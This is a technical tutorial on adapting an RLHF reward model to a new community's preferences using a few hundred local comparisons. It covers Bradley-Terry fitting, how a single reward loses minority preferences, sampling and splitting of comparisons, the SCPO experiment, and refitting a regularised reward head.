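# Adapting a reward model to a new community with a few hundred local comparisons

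## What a reward model learns and what changes for a new community

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward, which estimates how much people would like that response. Developers use it mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce responses with high rewards. They also use it to pick the best of several candidate responses. A reward model fitted to one population's choices often predicts another population's preferences poorly, and a small community can rarely supply the tens of thousands of choices that a new model would need. Adaptation keeps the existing model (the source reward model) and fits a small correction to it from a few hundred local comparisons. In each comparison, a member of the new group (the target community) judges which of two responses to a prompt is better.

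### From choices to scores

A reward model learns from triples, each containing a prompt, the response a person chose and the response that person rejected. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that people make these choices under instructions, in a cultural context and often in a hurry, and that two reasonable annotators may disagree. The choices are therefore not ground truth in the way that answers to arithmetic problems are.

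Most reward models connect choices to scores through the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how people choose. If r(x, A) is the reward of response A to prompt x, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Fitting means finding the parameters that make the observed choices as probable as possible, or equivalently that minimise the log-loss, the average over all comparisons of

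−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

A comparison adds about 0.05 to the sum if the model ranks it correctly by a margin of 3, and about 3.05 if the model ranks it wrongly by the same margin, so confident mistakes dominate the fit. The formula uses only differences in reward, so adding the same constant to every score does not change the sum.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) built a reward model in what became the usual way. They took a language model already fine-tuned to summarise Reddit posts, added a randomly initialised linear layer on top, and trained the whole model on human choices between summaries. The language model, called the backbone, turns a prompt x and response y into a vector of features φ(x, y), which developers usually read off at the last token. The added layer, called the reward head, computes a weighted sum of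 these features, r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y).

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), a method for adapting rewards to individual users, used a backbone whose feature vector has 4,096 entries. With a backbone of that size, even the head, the smallest part of the model, has roughly ten weights for each comparison in a community that has 400.

### What one reward does with mixed groups

The Bradley-Terry formula contains a single reward function, so fitting it treats disagreement between annotators as noise. But Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024) argue in *PAL* that people's tastes differ systematically and don't just vary randomly around a universal one.

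*MiCRo* (2025) models the choices of a mixed population as an average of each group's Bradley-Terry probabilities, weighted by the group's share of the population. Suppose half the annotators prefer detailed answers and half prefer short ones, equally strongly. The average probability of choosing either answer is 50%, so the fitted model gives both the same reward. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) use this case in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* to show how a single reward can be wrong for everyone.

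Unequal groups distort the reward more and can reverse the ranking. If 80% of annotators mildly prefer A (a lead of 1 on their reward scale) and 20% strongly prefer B (a lead of 5), the population picks A in 0.8 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.007 = 58.6% of comparisons, and the fitted reward puts A ahead by 0.35. But B has the higher average utility across the two groups, by 0.2. The fitted reward loses almost all of the strength of the minority's preference, because a person can do no more than choose B every time. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) shows more generally that contexts with a single comparison each reveal the average probability of a choice, which can favor a different option than the average utility does.

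*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) illustrates the problem with an invented college-admissions chatbot. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly and hurts the poorer students a great deal. The paper calls the users' income hidden context, meaning information that affects their choices but isn't given to the model.

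The same paper proves that, given unlimited data, uniformly sampled pairs and a reward function free to take any value, the fitted rewards rank responses by Borda count, which is how often each response beats the others on average. This ranking can differ from majority rule. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 60% to 40%, so majority rule puts A first. But B gets 40% of the votes against A and all of the votes against C, an average of 70% compared with A's 60%, so the fitted model puts B first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures that RLHF inherits from Borda voting.

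A pooled reward does not always follow the majority. On a single pair of responses, the majority prevails if the two groups feel about equally strongly, but over many responses the outcome depends on the whole pattern of rankings. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proves an impossibility result for aligning a model to diverse preferences with one reward, and illustrates it with a setting in which the majority's preferences prevail and the minority's have no effect. Minorities can also lose out in practice. The position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models systematically mispredicted minority annotators while predicting the majority well. A target community may be such a minority in the source data, or may be absent from it.

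### The correction, with an example

Every method of adaptation can be written as

r_target(x, y) = r_source(x, y) + δ(x, y),

where δ is the correction. Taken alone the equation is empty, since any two reward functions differ by something. It becomes useful once a method restricts δ to a form that a few hundred comparisons can pin down. Setting δ to zero gives back the source model, and only differences in δ between two responses affect a prediction.

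Suppose the backbone represents only three features: thoroughness, formality and directness. Someone asks whether a business plan is any good. Response A is thorough and blunt, with features (1.5, 0.5, 2.0). Response B is more formal and hedges, with features (1.0, 1.0, 0.5). A differs from B by (0.5, −0.5, 1.5), and A's lead in reward is the sum of these differences, each multiplied by a population's weight for that feature.

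| Population | Thoroughness | Formality | Directness | Lead of A | Probability of preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.60 | 83% |
| Near community | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 72% |
| Far community | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.7 | −0.85 | 30% |

For the near community, the correction to the weights is (−0.1, 0.3, −0.3). The source model already ranks the right response higher but is too confident in that ranking. For the far community, the correction is (−0.1, 0.3, −1.5), which differs only in the weight on directness, because this community dislikes it. The source model ranks the wrong response higher for this community. Its preference accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the preferred response gets the higher score, would be 72% on repeated judgements of this pair in the near community and 30% in the far one. Its log-loss in the far community would be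 about 1.30, compared with 0.69 for giving each response a 50% chance of being preferred. If a community cared about something else, such as whether the advice respects a religious rule on lending, the model would need a feature that isn't in any of the three columns.

### Where each method puts the correction

The simplest method replaces the reward head w with a newly fitted w′ and leaves the backbone unchanged. Then δ = (w′ − w) · φ(x, y). The new head can reweight existing features or flip their signs, but it cannot create new ones. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) change φ itself by adding a trainable product of two thin matrices to some of the backbone's frozen weight matrices.

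Other methods use plenty of existing data from source communities, groups or users. Bose and colleagues learn a reward basis, a small set of shared reward functions, from such users, and a newcomer's comparisons determine only how much weight each function gets. Poddar and colleagues give the reward model an extra input called a latent code, a vector that a second network, the encoder, computes from a person's comparisons. The newcomer's data therefore changes this input but none of the networks' parameters. Meta-learning uses many source communities to find a starting point for the fit, or a probability distribution over corrections, so that a few local comparisons are enough. It can be combined with any of the other forms because it can supply the starting point for a head or an adapter.

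### The datasets behind the evidence

Research on these methods often uses the same three datasets. All three identify individuals, so results on them are primarily about adapting to a person.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains ratings that 1,500 people born in 75 countries gave to responses from 21 language models in 8,011 live conversations. Each rating is linked to a pseudonymous identifier and a detailed profile of the participant, and researchers turn the ratings into comparisons. The participants were all English-speaking crowdworkers, and the sample leans towards white, Western and educated people, so even its country groups cover only a small part of the communities they might represent.

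Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit TL;DR dataset contains 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. It records which worker made each judgement, which let Bose and colleagues treat 40 workers, each with at least 50 judgements, as separate users. The dataset probably understates how much people differ, because Stiennon and colleagues trained the workers to agree with the researchers about what makes a good summary. Chen and colleagues criticise such rubrics for removing these differences.

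PersonalLLM, by Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), pairs 10,402 open-ended prompts with eight responses each from strong language models. Each simulated user is a randomly weighted sum of ten existing reward models, and the creators do not claim that these users closely resemble people. The design also favours methods that fit weighted sums of shared rewards, because the simulated users are built the same way.

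### A community and an individual

A community can supply more comparisons than one person can. When Bose and colleagues split PRISM by user, each new participant had an average of 3.87 comparisons to adapt from. Fifty people who give eight comparisons each supply 400, which is enough to fit corrections that couldn't be fitted from any one person's eight.

Members of a community disagree with one another, which limits how accurate a single reward for the whole community can be. If a share p of the community prefers A on some pair, a single reward can match at most the larger of p and 1 − p of the judgements on that pair. The highest accuracy a community reward can reach is the average of that quantity over all pairs. In the near community above, even a perfectly corrected model would match only 72% of the judgements on the business-plan pair.

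The Reddit data allows a rough estimate of this ceiling. Stiennon and colleagues found that their workers agreed with each other 72% of the time. If the judgements are independent and come from the same pool of workers, the ceiling lies between 72% and 83%. A perfect shared reward would score 72% if the workers were unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the rest, and 83% if every pair were equally contested, with an 83–17 split on each. An existing reward model, used unchanged, scored 56.8% in the tests that Bose and colleagues ran on the 40 workers, so there is room for improvement, but much less than the gap to 100%.

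Members of a real community still disagree, even when they share a nationality. In PRISM's US sample, which Kirk and colleagues recruited to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity, participants picked even the most popular language model only 45% of the time when it appeared among up to four responses. (A four-way choice is harder to win than a two-way one, so this does not show that a majority would reject that model head to head.) The points above about mixed groups therefore also apply within the target community. A correction fitted on its pooled comparisons averages over its members, so a minority's preferences can be lost, just as the community's were in the source model.

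There is also a limit to how well a model can predict one person's preferences, because people are not fully consistent. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 of the original PRISM participants back two years later to compare four language models. A person's ratings and ranking from the same trial agreed on the favourite in 68.8% of cases.

The same experiment gives a reason not to assume that finer targeting always helps. It compared a model fine-tuned on each participant's own earlier ratings with one fine-tuned on everyone's pooled ratings. On first responses, participants chose the personalised model in 31.8% of trials, the pooled model in 28.5%, and the generic model that both started from in 22.0%, with 25% expected by chance. After longer conversations, the two fine-tuned models no longer differed significantly in how often participants ranked them first. These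 were language models targeted at individuals, so the result does not apply directly to a reward model for a community. Still, it suggests that much of the apparent benefit of adaptation can come from fitting on a broader set of people. A fair test of a local correction therefore needs to compare it with both the untouched source model and a pooled refit, which is a single reward head trained on all the source users' comparisons together.

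## Collecting local comparisons and measuring how the community differs

A team limited to 300 local comparisons will learn far more about the community by asking a hundred people for three each than by asking ten people for thirty each, because one person's judgements resemble one another. Somebody who dislikes blunt answers will reject them in pair after pair, so their thirtieth judgement adds little information about the rest of the community.

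### Whom to ask, and what to ask them

Suppose K people make m comparisons each, n = Km in total, and the team wants an average over all of them, such as the share that the source model ranks correctly. Let each outcome have variance s², let two outcomes from the same person have correlation ρ, and let outcomes from different people be uncorrelated. The variance of the average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances of s² and n(m − 1) covariances of ρs², so

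Var(average) = (s²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Survey statisticians call the bracket the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the number of independent comparisons that would be equally precise. With ρ = 0.1, 300 comparisons are worth the following:

| People | Comparisons each | Design effect | Equivalent independent comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 3.9 | 77 |
| 25 | 12 | 2.1 | 143 |
| 100 | 3 | 1.2 | 250 |

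Asking the same ten people for more comparisons soon stops helping, because the equivalent number approaches K/ρ as m grows. For ten people, that limit is 100.

The value 0.1 is illustrative, and an estimate from a pilot can replace it. For a yes-or-no outcome with average p, ρ equals the variance of people's individual rates divided by p(1 − p). If the source model ranks 60% of comparisons correctly overall, a ρ of 0.1 means that its accuracy has a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points across people.

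Uneven contributions also make the comparisons less informative. If five people supply 40 comparisons each and twenty others supply 5 each, m in the formula becomes the sum of the squared contributions divided by their total, about 28. The 300 comparisons then carry as much information as about 80 independent ones, barely more than if ten people had each supplied 30. Capping the number of comparisons per person prevents this.

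A large sample is not necessarily representative. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between responses that expressed different values, and in every country their preferences ranged widely, from traditional to secular and from valuing security to valuing self-expression. The preferences of a few volunteers from one mosque or university department could fall almost anywhere in that range.

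Asking hired stand-ins what a community would prefer measures how outsiders see the community, which is different from collecting local comparisons. Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) could not recruit enough members of eight Reddit forums for *COMPO*, so they hired people who resembled the members and asked them which of two answers would get more upvotes there. Only 58% of these annotators used the forum even occasionally, and their agreement was modest (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

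The form of the question also affects the answers. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports cases where annotators' ratings of single responses disagreed with their rankings of the same responses as a pair. Annotators mostly explained a rating by describing what was good about that response, and a ranking by describing the differences between the two. Turning ratings into pairs also discards how strong a preference was. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs built from PRISM's ratings. In one example, a Chilean participant rated two answers about cheating in exams 94 and 93 out of 100, and that pair has the same kind of label as one rated 100 and 1. Asking for a direct choice, with an option to mark it as close, avoids the problem.

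### Splitting by person

The team must hold back some comparisons to test the correction, and it should put all of a person's judgements in either the training set or the test set. If one person's judgements appear in both, the correction can learn that person's habits in training, which raises its test score. The score then measures how well the model predicts more judgements from the same volunteers, but the team wants to know how well it predicts judgements from members who weren't surveyed.

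With 80 people and five comparisons each, the team could train on 60 people and test on the other 20. It could also divide the 80 into five groups of 16 and test on each group in turn after training on the other four, so that everybody is tested once. Any setting tuned by looking at results, such as the learning rate or the strength of shrinkage, needs a separate group of people who are not in the final test. If the same two responses appear in both the training and test sets, the model can succeed by memorizing which one the community liked, so a claim about new prompts requires new prompts in the test set.

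Having several people judge some of the same comparisons within each set is still useful. In Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset, at least ten people judged each of 2,582 groups of responses. Repeated judgements like these let a team estimate the highest accuracy a reward model could reach for its own community.

### Choosing the pairs

Comparisons provide no information about the weight of a quality if the two responses in every pair have it equally. In the business-plan example, if both answers in every pair were equally direct, the near and far communities would choose with identical probabilities, and no method could tell them apart.

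Ordinary sampling from language models makes this failure likely. Zhang and colleagues drew sets of four responses to everyday prompts from each of 21 models and used an AI judge to classify the values in them. On average, only 15% of the sets included a response that leaned towards traditional values, and 30% included one that leaned towards survival values, meaning economic and physical security. When the researchers told a model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values", the shares rose to 60% and 53%. Standard training methods also worked poorly for steering language models towards these values with the original PRISM responses, and much better with the deliberately varied ones. The experiment tested language models on broad value dimensions, but a reward model's data has the same gap.

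Once the candidate responses differ, the team has to decide which pairs to show people. Three rules are common, and each distorts something different.

Random pairs drawn from the prompts that members will send give an unbiased estimate of the source model's accuracy, but many of the comparisons will be on questions where everyone agrees.

Oversampling **disputed topics** yields more disagreement per comparison, but it makes the community look further from the source than it is. Suppose 10% of real prompts concern disputed topics, and the source model is right on 40% of those and 65% of the rest. Its accuracy on real prompts is 62.5%, but its accuracy on a sample with half its pairs on disputed topics would be 52.5%. The team can correct the estimate by weighting each topic by its share of real prompts, provided it recorded how it drew the pairs.

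There is a mathematical argument for choosing pairs on which the source model is unsure. In the Bradley-Terry model, the information a comparison carries about the weights is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the true probability of the choice. This product is 0.25 for a tie and 0.045 for a reward difference of 3, so a near-tie is more than five times as informative as a pair with that difference, if the features differ equally. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) builds a selection method on this idea and reports that it produces more accurate reward models than earlier selection methods.

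The p in that formula is the target community's probability, but the team has only the source model's estimate of it. On the business-plan pair, the source model gives A an 83% chance, for an information value of 0.14, while A's real chance in the far community is 30%, for a value of 0.21. Selecting pairs by the source model's uncertainty therefore undervalues those on which it is confidently wrong. Selecting this way also makes the first accuracy estimate useless, because even a perfect model would score little better than 50% on near-ties.

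Evidence on whether active selection beats random sampling is mixed and comes from other settings. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) found that actively selected data beat a random sample of equal size, but with 256,000 examples and for models that score individual steps of reasoning. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found no reliable gain over random pairs when they trained language models directly on preferences supplied by AI judges. They selected prompts on which the model's outputs varied most, then the pairs with the largest reward margins, so their study hardly tests the case for near-ties. Their method also made each round of selection and training take about 20 times as long. A team with a few hundred comparisons has little reason to build such a system. Drawing the test pairs at random, and choosing some of the training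 pairs from suspected disputes, is simpler and easier to correct for afterwards.

### First measurements

Before fitting anything, the team should run the unchanged source model on the local comparisons. They should first measure its accuracy and compare that with its accuracy on the source population. A local accuracy of 62% is a drop of only 2 points if the model scores 64% on the source population, but a drop of 16 points if it scores 78%.

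Calibration is the match between predicted probabilities and actual choices. Among pairs where the model gives its favourite an 80% chance, members should choose that favourite about 80% of the time. With so little data, a single number is more stable than a detailed curve. Let d be the source model's reward margin, and fit the slope a in

P(A preferred to B) = σ(a × d).

A slope of 1 means the model's confidence is about right. A slope between 0 and 1 means the model tends to favor the right response but is overconfident, a slope near 0 means its margins are useless for predicting members' choices, and a negative slope means members tend to choose the opposite. The slope on the business-plan pair alone would be 0.59 for the near community and −0.53 for the far one. Many reward models are overconfident even on their source population, and disagreement among members flattens the slope further,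 so here too the comparison with the source population matters more than the distance from 1.

A residual is the share of members who chose the option the source scores higher, minus the share the source predicted. For the business-plan pair it is −11 points in the near community and −53 in the far one. Averaging residuals by topic can show where the source's predictions are off, but the averages are noisy. Three hundred comparisons spread evenly over ten topics leave thirty per topic, which gives each average a standard error of about 9 points even if all the judgements are independent. Even if no topic differed, there would be a 40% chance that at least one of the ten appeared significant at the 5% level. The team should choose a short list of topics before looking at the residuals, and use fresh comparisons to check any that appear to differ.

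### Telling the three kinds of difference apart

A community may weigh the same qualities differently, dislike a quality that the source model rewards, or care about something that the model's features do not capture. Overall accuracy cannot distinguish these cases. Suppose directness decides 20% of pairs, and the source model predicts 30% of those correctly and 72% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is about 64%, which could also result from a mild change of weights, even though the community's preference on directness is reversed.

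A better check uses a few qualities that people can name and measure, such as length, formality and directness. Keep the source margin d as it is and fit only an extra term:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(d + γ · Δz),

where Δz holds the differences between the two responses in the named qualities and γ holds the corrections to their weights. Then estimate the source's own weights by regressing its margins on the same qualities. In the business-plan example, adding the correction leaves the weight on directness positive for the near community, which is a change of weight, and makes it negative for the far one, which is a reversal.

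Reweighting a model's existing features can't correct errors caused by a missing one. If two answers about a loan are equally thorough, formal and direct, but only one respects the religious rule on lending, a model without a feature for that rule sees no difference between them. It gives each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, whatever its weights. If nine out of ten members choose the compliant answer, the model is missing a feature that affects their choice.

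| Difference | Source model on the affected pairs | After refitting the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Change of weights | Mostly right, with the wrong confidence | Errors shrink for new people, and signs stay the same |
| Reversal | Wrong more often than right, sometimes confidently | Errors shrink for new people, and a sign flips |
| Missing feature | Close to guessing | Errors remain although members agree with one another |

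The last diagnosis holds only if members agree with each other, because noisy judgements also leave a model's accuracy close to chance. Repeated judgements of the same pairs are worth collecting because they measure this agreement.

This question is harder to settle with the full feature vector than with a few named qualities. With 4,096 features and 300 comparisons, some set of weights will almost always rank every training pair correctly, even if the labels are random. Showing that a refit works therefore requires testing it on people outside the training set. If it fails on them, the feature may be missing, or it may be present but too hard to find with 300 comparisons, and it is often impossible to tell which from so little local data.

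Members' own explanations can suggest what to look for. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a more systematic method, which compresses a set of preferences into readable principles and uses AI annotators to evaluate them. The method is meant to expose biases in feedback, but a team could also run it on the pairs that a refitted model still gets wrong, then ask members whether they hold the proposed principle.

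### What Reddit shows about differences between communities

Subreddits are the largest source of evidence on real communities, as opposed to individuals. Kumar and colleagues collected about 1.4 million training pairs of comments from 187 subreddits. They counted one comment as preferred to another if it was posted later but received at least twice as many upvotes, since earlier comments have more time to collect votes. For each of five subject areas, they trained one kind of reward model that was given only the post and the comment, and another that was also given the subreddit's name.

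| Subject area | Accuracy without the name | Accuracy with the name | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 66.1% | 66.2% | 4,263 |
| History | 64.1% | 65.2% | 714 |
| Finance | 65.7% | 66.0% | 6,005 |
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3% | 64.5% | 18,412 |
| Politics | 63.4% | 64.2% | 6,431 |

The gains average 0.7 points, and the paper gives no error bars. Based on the test set sizes, only the gain for gender and sexuality looks clearly larger than sampling noise, and this estimate treats pairs as independent even though several can come from one thread.

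The communities may still differ considerably. A post often reveals where it appeared, so the model without the subreddit's name could already adjust to the community. In Kumar and colleagues' language models, the name helped less when a classifier could guess the subreddit from the post, which supports this explanation. A wrong name also made the results worse. When they gave a language model the name of a random subreddit from the same area, GPT-4 preferred the result to the correctly labelled one in only 41% to 48% of cases. However, upvote totals hide disagreement within each subreddit, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they treat each one as homogeneous.

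*PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) examines what the differences between communities consist of. It uses 19 attributes, of which nine are stylistic, such as verbosity, sarcasm and directness, and ten are basic values, such as tradition and security. A large language model rewrote comments at five levels of each attribute, and a separate small model for each attribute learned to recognise the levels. A preference model then learned how much weight to give each attribute in a given context. Across 45 subreddits, it reached an average accuracy of 84.9%, compared with 80.9% for an ordinary reward model. Most of that gain did not come from the attributes, since a version without them that had information about when comments appeared reached 83.7%.

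The learned weights differ in ways that regular readers of these forums would recognise. Verbosity matters most in r/AskHistorians, which expects long, sourced answers, and directness matters least there. Sarcasm matters most in r/MaliciousCompliance. But these attention weights can't be negative, so they measure how much an attribute matters, not whether people like it. A community that loves sarcasm could receive the same weight for it as one that hates it. Simple correlations do show direction, and for comment length it reverses faintly between two forums. Longer comments tended to do better in r/AskHistorians (a correlation of 0.12) and slightly worse in r/HighQualityGifs (−0.06).

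PrefPalette used thousands of pairs per community, so it shows that communities differ, but not that a few hundred comparisons are enough to detect the differences. Its models were trained on comments from 2022, and their average accuracy fell to 69.3% on comments from January 2023, while the ordinary reward model's fell to 56.2%. Votes on Reddit may drift faster than considered judgements do, but a team should still record when it collected each comparison.

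### Training on disagreements: the SCPO experiment

Since the source model already gets many local comparisons right, it may make sense to train only on those it gets wrong. Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization (SCPO), by Oh, Deepak and colleagues, starts from this idea and adds a safeguard. Their study is one of the few published tests of adapting a reward model to groups of people, using PRISM participants from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. The researchers left out the United States and Britain, which they treated as representing majority opinion. They assigned 85% of each country's participants to the training group and 15% to the test group.

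The two source models were an older, smaller reward model from the OpenAssistant project and the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 reward model. Each served both as the fixed "global" model that scored the local pairs and as the starting point for training.

The method has two parts. Let p be the probability that the global model gives to the response the local participant actually preferred. The filter keeps a pair only if p is below a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5 it keeps exactly the pairs on which the global model disagrees with the participant, about 41% of the training data for OpenAssistant. The weighting then multiplies each remaining pair's loss by

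W = min(p / (1 − p), 1)^(1/β),

where β controls how sharply the weight falls. With β = 1, a pair on which the global model slightly disagrees (p = 0.45) has a weight of 0.82, and one on which it strongly disagrees (p = 0.05) has a weight of 0.05.

The paper's verbal definition contradicts this formula. It calls a preference "divergent" when p is high, and says this means the global model strongly prefers the response that participants rejected, but under the formula p would then be low. The method itself is consistent across the formula, the filter and the worked examples, so the verbal definition appears to have swapped the two responses.

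Oh, Deepak and colleagues tested each model on two sets of pairs from the held-out participants. One contains all their pairs, and the other contains only those that the global model ranks wrongly, so the global model scores zero on it. These are the averages over seven countries for the OpenAssistant model. The last column can be calculated from the other two and the global model's accuracy.

| Training | All local pairs | Pairs the global model ranked wrongly | Global model's correct rankings kept |
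|---|---|---|---|
| None (global model) | 58.6% | 0% | 100% |
| Plain fine-tuning on all pairs | 62.1% | 27.4% | 87% |
| Filter only | 46.9% | 63.0% | 35% |
| Weights only | 61.1% | 18.2% | 92% |
| Filter and weights | 62.7% | 40.6% | 78% |
| Filter and weights, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% | 88% |

Filtering alone failed badly because the model learned to correct most of the global model's mistakes but lost about two thirds of what the global model had gotten right.

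The filter creates bias because it selects pairs by how members judged them. At a threshold of 0.5, it keeps only the pairs where members' choices contradict the global model, so reversing all of the model's rewards would rank the whole training set correctly. This would happen even if the community had the same tastes as the source population. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model predicted that members would choose the higher-scored answer 75% of the time, and they did. The filter would discard those choices and keep the other 25% as evidence that the model is wrong. Choosing pairs before anyone has judged them, as in uncertainty sampling, avoids this bias.

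Tülu 3's accuracy was 62.6% without adaptation and 39.1% with filtering alone. Flipping every ranking would have given about 37.4%, so the filtered result is close to a complete reversal.

The weights limit the damage by changing which pairs affect training most. Under the ordinary log-loss, a pair updates the model with a strength of 1 − p, so confident mistakes have the largest effect. Multiplying by W (with β = 1) changes the initial strength to the smaller of p and 1 − p, so near-ties have the largest effect, and changing the order of a near-tie disturbs few confident rankings. But the method also gives the least weight to the clearest evidence of a reversal. If a member of the far community prefers response B in the business-plan pair, SCPO gives that judgement a weight of only 0.20.

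Oh, Deepak and colleagues defend discounting strong disagreements by arguing that these are more likely to be errors, and some of their examples support this. In one of the most extreme cases, a preferred answer about slices of cheesecake trails off into computer code. But this rule cannot distinguish a mistake from a firmly held view.

The untuned full method beats plain fine-tuning by 0.6 points on average, but without Mexico, plain fine-tuning leads by 62.3% to 61.9%. The paper does not state how many pairs each country supplied, but the reported percentages are consistent with test sets of 122 pairs for Mexico and between 281 and 462 for the other countries. If training participants contributed pairs at the same rate as test participants, the training sets would have held roughly 700 pairs for Mexico and up to 2,600 for Chile, so most would have been well above a few hundred before filtering.

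The paper's error bars come from three training runs that shuffled the same data in different orders. They leave out the larger uncertainty about which participants ended up in the test set, which would have only three or four people for a country with just over 20 respondents. Scores also vary between runs, with 61.0% in a separate sweep over filter thresholds and 62.7% in the main results for what appears to be the same untuned setting.

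The tuned version leads plain fine-tuning by 1.3 points. But its settings match the best values in sweeps on the test pairs, and the paper describes no separate validation set, so some of that lead probably comes from choosing settings on the test pairs. A control experiment supports the filter better. With the weights in place, the filtered pairs gave an average accuracy of 63.7%, compared with 60.3% for the same number of random pairs. This comparison used the tuned threshold of 0.7, which also keeps pairs that the global model ranked correctly but with low confidence.

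The researchers also compared the adapted models' scores with people's answers to opinion surveys in four countries. Average similarity rose from 83.0% to 89.7%, although Australia's figure fell slightly. But they had picked these countries because SCPO did best there in the main experiment.

None of the methods helped much on Tülu 3. Plain fine-tuning moved the average from 62.6% to 62.9%, weights alone reached 63.0%, and the full method lowered it to 61.4%. The appendix mentions low-rank adapters for Tülu 3 but doesn't make clear whether the OpenAssistant runs changed all the parameters, so the two sets of results may differ in more than the source model. Even so, Tülu 3 with no local data matched or beat the OpenAssistant model that had been given plain fine-tuning on the local pairs. So some of what the filter classed as country-specific preference must have been weakness in the older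 reward model.

The experiment also lacks a pooled baseline, meaning a model fine-tuned on PRISM participants from all countries. OpenAssistant's 3.6-point improvement from plain fine-tuning may therefore reflect Chilean or Canadian preferences, or only what the model could have learned from any PRISM participants.

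## Fitting a new reward head on a frozen model

Refitting the reward head, with the backbone left unchanged, is the cheapest correction that can change how a model ranks responses.

### Logistic regression on feature differences

The team runs the backbone once over both responses in every local comparison and saves the features. For comparison i, it subtracts the rejected response's features from those of the chosen one:

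z_i = φ(x_i, chosen) − φ(x_i, rejected).

A head w gives the chosen response a lead of w · z_i, so the Bradley-Terry loss is the sum of −log σ(w · z_i). This is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, with feature differences as inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training in general as logistic regression on reward differences. With a frozen backbone the inputs are fixed, so the problem is convex and an optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The saved differences for 300 comparisons take about 5 megabytes, and a laptop can fit the head in seconds. The regression must not include an intercept. Every z_i is the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's, so every example has the same label and an intercept could fit the data perfectly without using the features.

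With 4,096 weights and 300 comparisons, some head will almost always rank every training pair correctly. Multiplying that head's weights by ten also multiplies the reward differences by ten, which lowers the loss further, so logistic regression without regularization has no finite solution. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) cites earlier proofs that the squared error in the estimated reward differences grows in proportion to d/n, the number of weights divided by the number of comparisons, unless the method makes further assumptions about the weights.

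### A penalty for leaving the source head

The natural assumption is that the community resembles the source population until its comparisons show otherwise. The team can build this in by choosing the head w that minimises

Σ −log σ(w · z_i) + (λ/2) ‖w − w_source‖²,

where the second term is the squared distance from the source head and λ sets how much that distance costs. A very large λ gives back the source model, and a λ close to zero gives back the unconstrained fit.

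If w = w_source + δ, the lead becomes d_i + δ · z_i, where d_i is the source model's own margin for the chosen response. This is the same regression that the team used to diagnose differences in a few named qualities, but with all the backbone's features in place of those qualities. Ordinary software usually shrinks the weights it fits towards zero, so the team supplies d_i as a fixed offset and has the software fit and shrink only δ. Shrinking w would erase what the source model learned about features that the local comparisons don't test.

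Setting the derivative of the penalised loss to zero gives

δ = (1/λ) Σ (1 − p_i) z_i,

where p_i is the probability that the fitted head gives to the choice the member actually made. The correction is therefore a sum of the observed feature differences, and choices that still look unlikely under the new head count the most. (SCPO's weights do the reverse and discount strong disagreements with the source.) If no local pair differs along some direction in feature space, the new head agrees with the source along that direction.

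The penalty has an exact interpretation as a prior, a statement of what the team believes before it sees the data. Suppose it believes that each of the community's weights is normally distributed around the source's weight with standard deviation τ. By Bayes' rule, the probability of w given the comparisons is then proportional to

exp(−‖w − w_source‖² / 2τ²) × Π σ(w · z_i).

The negative logarithm of this expression is the penalised loss with λ = 1/τ², plus a constant. The penalised fit is therefore the most probable head under a Gaussian prior centred on the source. If the team has data from other communities, it can learn the prior's centre and spread from that data instead of assuming them.

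### How far one weight moves

The effect of the penalty is easiest to see with a single unknown weight. Let x be the difference between two responses in one feature, and hold all the other weights fixed. The second derivative of the log-loss for one comparison is p(1 − p)x². Statisticians call this the Fisher information, and it measures how sharply the comparison pins down the weight. Let I be the total over all comparisons and ŵ the estimate without a penalty. Near ŵ, the log-loss is approximately (I/2)(w − ŵ)² plus a constant. Adding (λ/2)(w − w_source)² and minimising gives

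w = w_source + [I / (I + λ)] × (ŵ − w_source).

The bracket is the fraction of the distance from the source weight to the local estimate that the fitted weight moves.

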